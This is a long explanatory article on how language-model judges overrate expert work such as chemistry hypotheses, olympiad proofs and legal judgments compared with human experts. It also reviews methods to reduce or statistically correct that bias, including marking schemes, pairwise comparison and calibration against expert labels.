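Scoring the same hypotheses with both a strict judge and a loose one would help explain why the original judge gives higher scores than experts do. If the experts' scores follow the strict judge's and the original judge's scores follow the loose one's, the original judge is probably giving credit for direction.

In the counter-argument test, the judge scores a hypothesis, writes the best case that it does not match the reference, and then scores it again. The test measures how far the score falls. A specific link should hold up against the counter-argument. For the hydrogel proposal, it would be hard to argue that freeze-casting does not match directional freezing, but much easier to argue against the looser link between the Hofmeister series and guanidine sulfate.

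A judge may lower its score in response to any argument, good or bad, so a fall in the score doesn't prove leniency by itself. The researcher should also run the same procedure on full paraphrases of the reference, where every link is real. If scores fall by 0.2 points on paraphrases and by 1.0 on generated hypotheses, roughly 0.8 points of the original score for the hypotheses came from links that the judge itself could rebut.

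In the last test, the experts score the hypotheses without seeing the judge's output, then read its explanation for each key point and may change their scores. If they had missed real matches, they should raise their scores and be able to name the passage they overlooked. They should leave their scores unchanged if the judge was lenient. Experts who accept a link but don't raise the score are measuring something else, such as clarity.

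Experts may also defer to a confident explanation, so this test needs a control too. Some explanations should argue that a key point is present when the researcher knows it is missing. Suppose the experts in the invented example raise their average score from 2.6 to 3.4 after reading the judge's real explanations, but also raise it by 0.3 after reading false ones. About 0.5 of the 0.8-point rise would then reflect matches they had missed, which is a little under half of the original 1.2-point gap.

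## Where judges overrate other expert work, and where they do not

Nobody seems to have run these tests on the chemistry hypotheses, but researchers have compared judges with experts in other fields. Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because a marking scheme lists the steps that earn points, and an expert who withholds a point can usually name the step that fails. A chemist, by contrast, may mark a hypothesis down because it is unclear or impractical. If judges overrate proofs as well, the main reason is unlikely to be that they and the experts are scoring different qualities.

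### Olympiad proofs

The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad had six problems worth seven points each. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models try each problem four times. Four experts marked the proofs, two to a problem. All four had experience in national olympiad teams or the final stage of selection for them. Three models from early 2025 also marked the proofs, and each model had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer.

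The table gives average totals out of 42, calculated from the published scores.

| Proofs by | Experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four best models | 10.0 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| The other seven | 1.5 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 16.2 |
| All eleven | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

On average, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave 13 to 14 points more than the experts. On a 0-to-5 scale that would be about 1.5 to 1.7 points, similar to the gap in the chemistry study. Selection did not cause this gap, because the experts didn't mark only the proofs that a judge had liked. Petrov and colleagues found that these judges often awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning, which is leniency in the strict sense.

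The worst ratio was 22 to 1, with o3-mini giving its own proofs 19.5 points and the experts giving them 0.9. The ratio is so large in part because the experts' score is so small. The more serious problem is that o3-mini barely distinguished the better proofs from the worse ones. It gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, an open model from early 2025 that received 1.2 from the experts. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for a judge to follow.

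o4-mini came much closer to the experts, with an average excess of 4.8 points, or about 0.6 on a 0-to-5 scale. It still scored ten of the eleven models too high, and it favoured those made by OpenAI, its own developer. Its average excess was 8.5 points for OpenAI's four models and 2.8 for the other seven.

All three judges are now well out of date. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer judges on olympiad proofs that experts had already marked. The judges saw a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem, and a score of 6 or 7 out of 7 counted as a pass. In a sample of 200 proofs, the experts passed 57 and failed 143. The judges' counts below follow from Grayzel's published agreement statistics.

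| Judge | Proofs passed | Failed proofs it passed | Good proofs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 88 | 36 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 78 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 77 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 72 | 20 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 61 | 16 | 12 |

The first four judges err mostly toward leniency. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models of early 2026, each passed more than one in six of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which costs a small fraction as much to run, was the least lenient. It passed 34% of the full set of 1,000 proofs, almost exactly the experts' rate, while Gemma passed about half.

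Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad problems. Two experts gave marks within one point of each other on 85% of the resulting 48 proofs, and none of 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. Lower agreement doesn't by itself mean that the models were too generous.

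A judge can also identify an error and still score the work too high. This happened in two case studies in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where the judge named the student's main mistake but gave too high a mark. Leniency can therefore enter at the last step, when the judge assigns a score.

### Lenient in one field, harsh in another

Results in university mathematics are less uniform. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 problems from ten fields, had five models write proofs, and had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven language-model judges then scored the same proofs.

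Four of the judges stood out for overrating. Their average excess varied by field, and the highest was 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick (2025), 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max (2025), 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). These would be 0.9 to 1.8 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Llama and Qwen had their highest excess in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object with particular properties.

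With a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, the experts passed 67.7% of all proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 looks far better on this measure, at 72.2%, but only because two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed:

excess pass rate = 0.323 × 0.396 − 0.677 × 0.123 ≈ 0.045

As in the trivia test, the excess depends on how much of the work is good. If only one proof in ten had been good, the same error rates would have produced a pass rate of 44%, or somewhat less if many of the extra failed proofs were plainly wrong. Even GPT-5.2 Pro (2025), which Gonzalez and colleagues consider their strongest judge, passed 38% of the failed proofs.

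The bias was reversed in complex analysis, where Grok 4 (2025) scored proofs 0.15 below the experts on average and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 below. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) also scored algorithms slightly below the experts, by 0.07 and 0.05. Gonzalez and colleagues think that the experts accepted standard steps in proofs without a full derivation and the judges didn't. This is close to a construct difference, because the experts and judges differed on how much a proof has to spell out.

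Random error may explain some of the contrast between fields. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the models' performance in complex analysis as close to perfect, whereas in combinatorics the experts passed only 27.3% of the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and 9.1% of those by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025). Random error alone would lower the scores in complex analysis, where there are few bad proofs to pass by mistake, and raise them in combinatorics, where there are many.

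Gonzalez and colleagues also checked whether judges preferred models from their own family. They found almost no such preference, whereas Petrov and colleagues did find one with o4-mini. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended weakly to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, with correlations of about 0.16.

### A legal examination

Polish candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 on this task. The official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o (2024), the main judge in the chemistry study, also marked them, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

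The committee gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, all below the pass mark of 50. GPT-4o gave the same models 88, 90 and 85. Its scores were 63 points higher on average, equivalent to more than three points on a 0-to-5 scale.

| Criterion | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
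| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 28.0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| Logic | 10 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Language | 10 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

GPT-4o and the committee disagreed mostly about legal provisions and facts. The committee gave all three judgments a zero for legal provisions because it found misapplied and nonexistent articles, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. On language, GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1 and Claude only one point more than the committee did, which suggests the committee didn't score lower mainly because it disliked the writing.

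The best drafts imitated a real ruling well. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee found them convincing at first glance, but changed its mind after reading more closely. Three texts on a single case can't show how large such a gap usually is, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large on all three.

### Judges that were as strict as people, or stricter

The study closest in subject matter to the chemistry study points to the opposite conclusion. *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to propose medical hypotheses from chains of related papers. Ten experts, including doctors and biomedical scientists, rated 15 of its outputs from 1 to 5, and a judge apparently based on GPT-4 (2023) used the same scoring rules.

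| Quality | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.88 | 3.28 |
| Originality | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Feasibility | 4.22 | 3.20 |
| Impact | 3.69 | 3.42 |

The experts gave higher scores than the judge on all four qualities. Their higher scores for clarity are the opposite of what Yang and colleagues' explanation for the chemistry gap would suggest. With 15 examples, the smaller differences could be due to chance. There was also no published hypothesis to match, so the judge could not find loose links to one.

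A Swiss study does include a reference. Swiss court decisions come with headnotes, short official summaries of the main legal points. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) had models write headnotes, then had DeepSeek-V3 and two lawyers compare 189 of them with the official versions. The lawyers and DeepSeek-V3 used the same five criteria and did not see the full decisions. The lawyers' scores averaged 11.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's on a scale of 0 to 100.

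Under the rules, the official headnote was ideal and any departure from it was a fault. DeepSeek-V3 may have applied the rules literally, while the lawyers recognized different wording as legally equivalent. Its strict scores were also inaccurate, correlating with the lawyers' at only 0.26. The same model overrated university proofs in some fields by up to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, so leniency is not a fixed property of a model.

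Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, used GPT-5-mini (2025) both to write and to judge 30 reports on racial disparities in California sentencing. Although the model was judging its own work, it gave the reports an average of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.76 from human raters. The criteria were mostly checklist items, such as whether a report warned about a small sample. The scores differed most on whether a report explained the limits of the data, with 0.75 from the judge and 0.94 from the raters. The judge gave a higher score than the raters on only one item, the treatment of p-values.

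The fourth case uses a scale similar to the matched score. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models experiment on a simulator and work out the equation behind it. A judge then compared each proposed equation with the true one. A proposal earned a quarter of the marks for the relevant variables or trends, half for the published part of the equation, and full marks for the complete structure, including terms the researchers had added.

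The judge, GPT-5.4-mini (2026), could run code while judging. On a sample of 135 items, its agreement with the majority of five experts was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It scored 0.82 on a separate task, checking whether laws met scientific requirements such as physical constraints. GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 0.77 at deciding whether a model had recited a known formula from memory. All three figures were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. A judge that often gave a point or two too much on a five-level scale could hardly have reached 0.84, though the figures don't rule out a small bias.

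### What separates the cases

The table puts the average scores on a common scale, as percentages of the available marks.

| Work | Judge | Experts | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | o3-mini (2025) | 11% | 45% |
| Olympiad proofs | o4-mini (2025) | 11% | 22% |
| Polish judgments | GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 88% |
| Chemistry hypotheses, harder experiment | GPT-4o (2024) | 41% | 80% |
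| Medical hypotheses | GPT-4 (2023) | 69% | 55% |
| Statistical reports | GPT-5-mini (2025) | 76% | 71% |

Judges overrated work that experts considered poor and slightly underrated work that experts considered good. Random error would produce some of this pattern, as it would between fields of mathematics, and selection inflates the chemistry figure. But a judge that assigned scores at random would average about 50%, and GPT-4o scored both the Polish judgments and the chemistry hypotheses far higher, so it must have been giving credit for something.

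The Swiss headnotes don't fit the pattern either. DeepSeek-V3 gave the three systems in that comparison averages of 31 to 42 out of 100 on the full test set. If the lawyers scored them about 12 points higher, they thought the headnotes were middling at best, and the judge was still stricter than they were.

The type of decision explains more of the cases. A judge can see on the page whether a report mentions its sample size, and can compare an equation with the true one term by term. Judges gave too much credit when marking proofs and legal judgments, where they had to notice that a plausible step didn't follow or that a real article of law didn't apply. Petrov and colleagues' judges did so despite having a detailed marking scheme, and GPT-4o did so despite having the correct answer to the Polish case. Similarly, the small models that overrated search results mostly gave passages a little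 credit for looking relevant.

Stronger models judge better, but strength alone doesn't remove the bias. On identical proofs, o4-mini was much closer to the experts than o3-mini, yet judges released a year later still passed many failed proofs. Strength also doesn't explain the strict judges, since two of them date from 2023 and 2024. Evidence on the newest models is thin. Huang and colleagues' study included GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, both from 2026, but only as contestants. The judges were the older GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1.

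The human raters also differ between studies. Examiners and former olympiad contestants marked the work that judges overrated most. Vasu and colleagues hired their experts through a freelancing site, and Komarla required only undergraduate training in statistics. Any judge would look stricter next to less demanding raters, so some of the counterexamples may reflect how lenient the raters were. This objection is weaker for Huang and colleagues' result, which rests on the majority view of five experts.

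These studies support the claim that judges tend to overrate weak work that looks sound when the marks depend on finding its flaws. They count against the broader claim that judges overrate expert work in general. The chemistry study partly meets the narrower claim's conditions. Its experts gave the hypotheses in the harder experiment less than half marks on average, and GPT-4o almost never found a flaw in those in the easier one. But most of the matched score depends on whether a key point is present, which is closer to the comparison of equations that GPT-5.4-mini handled well. Unlike that comparison, where a term is either in an equation or not, the chemistry prompt also allowed credit for a "very related" concept.

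## Changing the judge's task to reduce overrating

Developers can't choose how hard their subject is to judge, but they can change what they ask the judge to do.

### Evidence for each key point

Because the chemistry prompt asks GPT-4o for a single score, nobody can tell afterwards whether a loose link or a real match earned it. A revised instruction could break the score into small decisions:

1. For each key point, copy the passage of the hypothesis that comes closest to covering it, or write "none".
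2. Does the passage contain the key point itself, rather than something related to it? Answer yes or no.
3. Does the hypothesis use it in the same role as the reference? Answer yes or no.
4. Quote any addition that would make the proposal fail, and name the fault.
5. Do not give a score.

A short program then checks that each quotation appears in the hypothesis and applies the matched-score scale. Two yes answers count as similar use of a key point, a yes followed by a no counts as different use, and a named fault counts as a flaw.

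An invented proposal for the deuterium paper could read, "A carbon cathode carrying ruthenium particles will attach deuterium to ring-shaped compounds. Heating the carbon in ammonia beforehand will make the cathode more active. Deuterated methanol will supply the deuterium."

| Key point | Passage | Present? | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium electrode | "A carbon cathode carrying ruthenium particles" | Yes | Yes |
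| Nitrogen-doped electrode | "Heating the carbon in ammonia" | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy water as deuterium source | "Deuterated methanol will supply the deuterium" | No | No |

The program gives this proposal a 3. Under the original wording, a judge could call methanol "very related" to heavy water and give the proposal a 5. The ammonia treatment still earns credit, although the proposal never mentions nitrogen doping. Whoever writes the list has to decide in advance whether doped carbon counts.

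A quotation proves only that the words are there. In the hydrogel case, a judge could quote the Hofmeister series and still answer yes for guanidine sulfate. Small errors also add up. Suppose a hypothesis contains none of three key points, and the judge wrongly accepts each one 10% of the time, independently. One accepted key point scores 2, two score 3 and three score 5, so the average is:

0.243 × 2 + 0.027 × 3 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 0.57

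That is still half a point of leniency, but a researcher can now see which key points it came from. This method makes the output longer for every hypothesis and has some trouble with key points spread over several sentences.

No published study seems to have tested such an instruction on the matched score. Tapwal and colleagues' evidence-first prompt is encouraging because it stopped judges from inventing differences between equivalent summaries. The closest test on rediscovery is *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the research question from a published machine-learning paper and had them run their own experiments. GPT-5.2 (2025) then split each agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into single claims, and marked which of the agent's claims the paper supported. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall is the share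 of the paper's claims that the agent recovered.

Measuring precision penalizes extra ideas, which don't lower the matched score unless the judge finds a flaw in them. A proposal with twelve ideas, including all three of the reference's key points, could get a matched score of 5. Its recall would be 1 but its precision only 0.25, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, would be 0.4.

Wang and colleagues checked a third of the reference instances by hand and report a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86 for the automatic procedure. If those figures describe its matches, about 5% of the matches it accepted were wrong and it missed 14% of the real ones. It would then have underrated overall, counting roughly 9% fewer matches than people did. But their claims were mostly statements such as "accuracy is lowest in the middle", which are easier to match than a chemical method.

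Penalizing extras also lowers the scores of proposals with good ideas that the paper does not contain. In *FIRE-Bench*, only 4.5% to 10.9% of each agent's unsupported claims were plausible alternatives, and most contradicted the paper or were irrelevant. Those agents were reporting experimental results, though, and a larger share of the extra ideas in an untested chemistry proposal could be reasonable.

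### Better marking material

A judge that isn't told what deserves credit may reward whatever looks like progress. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much marking material helps. In its dataset, ProofBench, experts gave scores from 0 to 7 to 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Six judges scored the proofs with no material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. The table shows each judge's average score minus the experts'.

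| Judge | No material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

The marking scheme reduced overrating far more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every judge's scores again, and GPT-4o's excess rose from 1.00 to 1.82. The chemistry prompt also supplies both the published hypothesis and its key points, so it might be worth trying the key points alone. But this could make the ranking less accurate. Without the reference solution, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on the order of the proofs fell from 0.48 to 0.38, on a measure where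 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A ProofBench marking scheme is more detailed than a list of key points. The scheme for one polynomial problem awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four steps and caps the total at 5 if the proof of the last step is flawed. It also lists what earns no points, such as merely stating a theorem. A chemistry list could include similar exclusions, for example that a deuterated alcohol doesn't count as heavy water.

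Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with both kinds of material and with neither. The material lowered o3's scores by 1.7 points on proofs that experts scored 0 to 2, but raised them by 0.8 points on proofs that experts scored 5 to 7. They also read the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most, by four points or more. In 80% of these, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. One such proof got 7 from o3 without the material and 1 with it. Because these were the most extreme disagreements between two versions of the same judge, the 80% doesn't show how often polished presentation misleads judges in general.

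Part of the improvement came from giving the judges the same marking schemes the experts had used. The average error for o3 was 1.68 points with no material, 0.96 with the experts' schemes, and between 1.16 and 1.20 with newly generated ones, so about 70% of the improvement remained when the schemes were no longer shared. In the chemistry study, where the prompt differs from the published scale, giving the judges and the experts identical instructions would be an easy first step.

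Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes for ProofBench, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also had Gemini 2.5 Pro derive its own marking schemes. The model grouped known solutions by approach, picked the group closest to the proof, broke the solution into main steps, and divided seven points among them before grading the proof. They tested this method on problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on proofs from MathArena, a site that publishes human marks for models' competition solutions.

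| Method | Average error, MathArena | Average error, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a derived marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| With a scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The one-step judge almost never scored a partly correct proof below 3, so it couldn't separate a little progress from none. Using a derived scheme moved the scores of weak proofs down towards the human marks. Averaging repeated runs of the one-step judge gave no consistent gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from more computation. The full procedure takes five model calls, but three don't depend on the proof and are needed only once per problem. In chemistry, a developer could likewise prepare one scheme per paper and reuse it for all 150 or so hypotheses.

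### Comparing hypotheses instead of scoring them

A judge that adds the same amount to every score can still tell which of two hypotheses is better. If b is the judge's constant bias and the errors are random, then:

score of A = quality of A + b + error in A

score of B = quality of B + b + error in B

Subtracting one line from the other removes the bias b, unless b differs between the hypotheses, as it would if the judge gave crowded proposals higher scores. The subtraction also removes the absolute level of quality. Two hypotheses that deserve scores of 1 and 2 give the same difference as two that deserve 4 and 5, so a comparison can't show whether either hypothesis is close to the reference.

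In *MOOSE-Chem2*, two chemistry PhD students ranked three hypotheses for each paper, one from each of three search methods. GPT-4o-mini (2024) compared each pair of hypotheses six times, and the researchers switched the order halfway through.

| Comparison | Experts: win / tie / loss | GPT-4o-mini: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical search against simple search | 76% / 16% / 8% | 74% / 19% / 8% |
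| Hierarchical search against repeated search | 75% / 18% / 8% | 53% / 34% / 13% |
| Repeated search against simple search | 63% / 22% / 16% | 55% / 34% / 11% |

GPT-4o-mini and the expert chemists ranked the methods in the same order, and the model didn't favor the winner more strongly than the chemists did. These results are totals, so they don't show how often the model and the chemists agreed on a particular pair. Hierarchical search won, but it earned only 23.0% of the available points for matching the published hypotheses, and simple search earned 9.9%.

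*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger contest in which 15 models proposed hypotheses for 988 cases, from biomedicine to accident investigation. When a judge scored the proposals from 1 to 5, 95% to 98% of the scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher, which left little room to tell models apart. The models' win rates ranged from 9% to 71% when the judge compared proposals in pairs instead. Over 1,500 comparisons, the judge's ranking agreed closely with the experts' (0.90 on the same measure of order), but the figure was only 0.53 in biomedicine.

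Zhong and colleagues also entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor. These hypotheses came fourth, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4, all from 2026. The judge was comparing quality, so a proposal could beat the published hypothesis without resembling it. For a rediscovery test, the judge would have to decide which proposal is closer to the reference. To recover an absolute score from these comparisons, a researcher could add texts with known content, such as the versions from the removal test. A proposal that beats the version with one key point but loses to the version with two probably deserves a 2 or a 3.

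Comparing every pair of hypotheses takes many judgments. The 150 hypotheses for one chemistry paper form 11,175 pairs, which require twice that many judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 149 comparisons, but it may not choose well. In a test by Ma and colleagues with 16 proofs per problem, scoring each proof with marking material picked better proofs than either a knockout or a full tournament.

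### Asking several judges

Averaging several judges reduces random error but leaves any bias they share. In the harder chemistry experiment, a panel of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would have given MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses an average of 2.90, which is further from the experts' ratings than GPT-4o's ratings alone were.

Even random error shrinks less than a developer might hope, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this by having each model vote several times on which of two answers was better. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The standard formula for averaging n votes whose errors have correlation ρ is:

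effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five votes from a Qwen3 model are therefore worth about 1.05 independent votes at most, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 or 1.4.

The smallest Qwen3 model chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, adding more would have lowered accuracy, to about 43% with five, because the judge was wrong more than half the time. The votes were so alike that adding more changed accuracy little. Yang, Hou and Yang found that panels of different models did worse than independent voting would predict, so mixing model families isn't enough to make errors independent.

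Repeated scoring can still help a developer pick the best of many hypotheses, because averaging the scores reduces noise and therefore the selection effect. When Ma and colleagues averaged five o3 runs on ProofBench, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.27 to 1.17 points, while the bias stayed at 0.02. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, but a rule that lets a minority of judges veto credit could lower the scores.

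### Scoring without a written verdict

A judge that writes no verdict can't talk itself into a match. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, took this approach with the 1,323 papers they used from ResearchBench. Each paper comes with its real hypothesis and 15 wrong alternatives. They gave an open model the background and research question, then measured how strongly it expected each successive word or word fragment (token) of a hypothesis:

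surprise = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log(probability of each token)

The hypothesis with the lowest surprise ranks first. A second version uses logits, the raw output values that the model converts into probabilities.

Across seven open models and both versions, the real hypothesis came first 33.0% of the time. GPT-5, which read all 16 hypotheses and named its top five, put the real one first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% by chance. In chemistry, GPT-5 did so 6.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the probability version. The best single result was 53.1%, from a Llama model with one billion parameters, but Rajwal and colleagues selected it from 14 combinations after seeing the results.

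One of their comparisons is unfair to GPT-5. They report that it ranked the real hypothesis above a given alternative only 37.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. But whenever GPT-5 left the real hypothesis out of its top five, they counted that hypothesis as losing to all 15 alternatives, including the ten that GPT-5 hadn't ranked either. Counting those ten as ties gives about 57%, which is still below the 69% to 74% that the open models achieved with the probability version.

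Low surprise may partly reflect good writing. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may be more fluent than the alternatives. They also tried only one prompt with one commercial model. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because the best results came from models whose training data ended in December 2023, before the papers appeared.

The main problem for the matched score is that the model isn't given the reference. Surprise measures how plausible a hypothesis is given the background, and a plausible hypothesis may contain none of the key points. A developer could calculate the surprise with and without the reference in the prompt and use the difference to measure relatedness. Rajwal and colleagues didn't test this measure, and shared vocabulary would probably inflate it. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial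 models don't provide.

### When a stricter judge is no better

The simplest change is to tell the judge to be harsh. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which let judges accept valid alternatives to the marking scheme, with a strict one, which told them to penalize any departure from it. Judges had the marking scheme and reference solution in both cases.

| Judge | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Agreement on order, flexible | Agreement on order, strict |
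|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The strict instruction lowered each judge's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This brought o4-mini and Gemini closer to the experts but made o3, which already had almost no bias, too harsh. All three became slightly worse at ranking the proofs. Subtracting a third of a point from every score would have lowered the averages about as much without changing the ranking. Strict instructions similarly made Usami and colleagues' judges miss real differences between answers.

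Even with the flexible instruction, Ma and colleagues' best judge scored 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. In one case, a model tried a wrong approach, started again and produced a valid proof. Human markers grade the final argument in such cases, but the judge also penalized the abandoned attempt.

A stricter judge of hypotheses would probably miss real matches that use unfamiliar wording. For example, a judge that requires the phrase "nitrogen doping" would reject the ammonia treatment and give the invented proposal a 2 instead of a 3. Its average score might move closer to the experts' even though it judged the chemistry less accurately. A developer should run both the paraphrase test and the removal test on a stricter prompt before adopting it.

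## Correcting judge scores with a sample of expert ratings

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. Experts score a calibration sample, a set of outputs that the judge has also scored. The developer uses the differences between the two sets of scores to estimate how far to adjust the judge's scores for the other outputs.

### Correcting a pass rate

The simplest case is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a hypothesis matches its reference. Let θ be the share of hypotheses that really match, q1 the judge's true positive rate and q0 its true negative rate. The judge passes a share q1 of the real matches and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the rest, so:

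judge's pass rate = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

Suppose 20% of a system's hypotheses really match, and the judge accepts 90% of real matches and rejects 70% of the others. The judged pass rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, more than double the true rate. The correction gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.2, the true rate.

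Now suppose the judge accepts 96% of real matches but rejects only 25% of the others. If the true match rate is 20%, it reports a rate of 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.79. With this judge, a system that never matched would score 75% and a perfect one would score 96%, so all possible scores fall within 21 points. The correction stretches those 21 points back to 100, which magnifies any error in the reported rate almost fivefold.

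The amount of stretching depends on the divisor, q0 + q1 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It equals Pc in the trivia study's model of leniency. It was 0.6 for the first judge and 0.21 for the second.

### When the correction is unstable

The experts' sample gives only estimates of q1 and q0, so the corrected rate needs a confidence interval that includes their uncertainty. If the judge scores n hypotheses, and the experts label m1 real matches and m0 others, then approximately:

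variance of θ = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q0 × (1 − q0) ÷ m0 + θ² × q1 × (1 − q1) ÷ m1] ÷ J²

Because the judge costs little to run, n can be large enough to make the first term close to zero. The other two terms shrink only if experts label more hypotheses. The table shows 95% intervals for a true rate of 20% when experts label 200 random hypotheses, 40 of which match.

| Method | 95% interval |
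|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 14% to 26% |
| Judge with rates of 90% and 70%, corrected | 10% to 30% |
| Judge with rates of 96% and 25%, corrected | 0% to 46% |
| Judge with rates of 95% and 95%, corrected | 17% to 23% |

With either of the judges from the examples, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and report the share of matches among the 200 labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal true positive and true negative rates needs both above about 89% for the correction to beat the labels alone at this true rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to give a narrower interval than the human labels did. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) was accurate enough to do so on an easier set of comparisons.

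A weaker judge could still save work if one calibration sample served for many systems, but then q1 and q0 have to be the same for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when they aren't. If two systems share the same q1 and q0, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves:

true difference = difference in pass rates ÷ J

For any judge that does better than chance, J is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the judge is perfect. Applying the same correction to two systems can therefore widen the gap between their scores but can't change which one is ahead. If the judge ranked them in the wrong order, the correction makes the mistake look larger.

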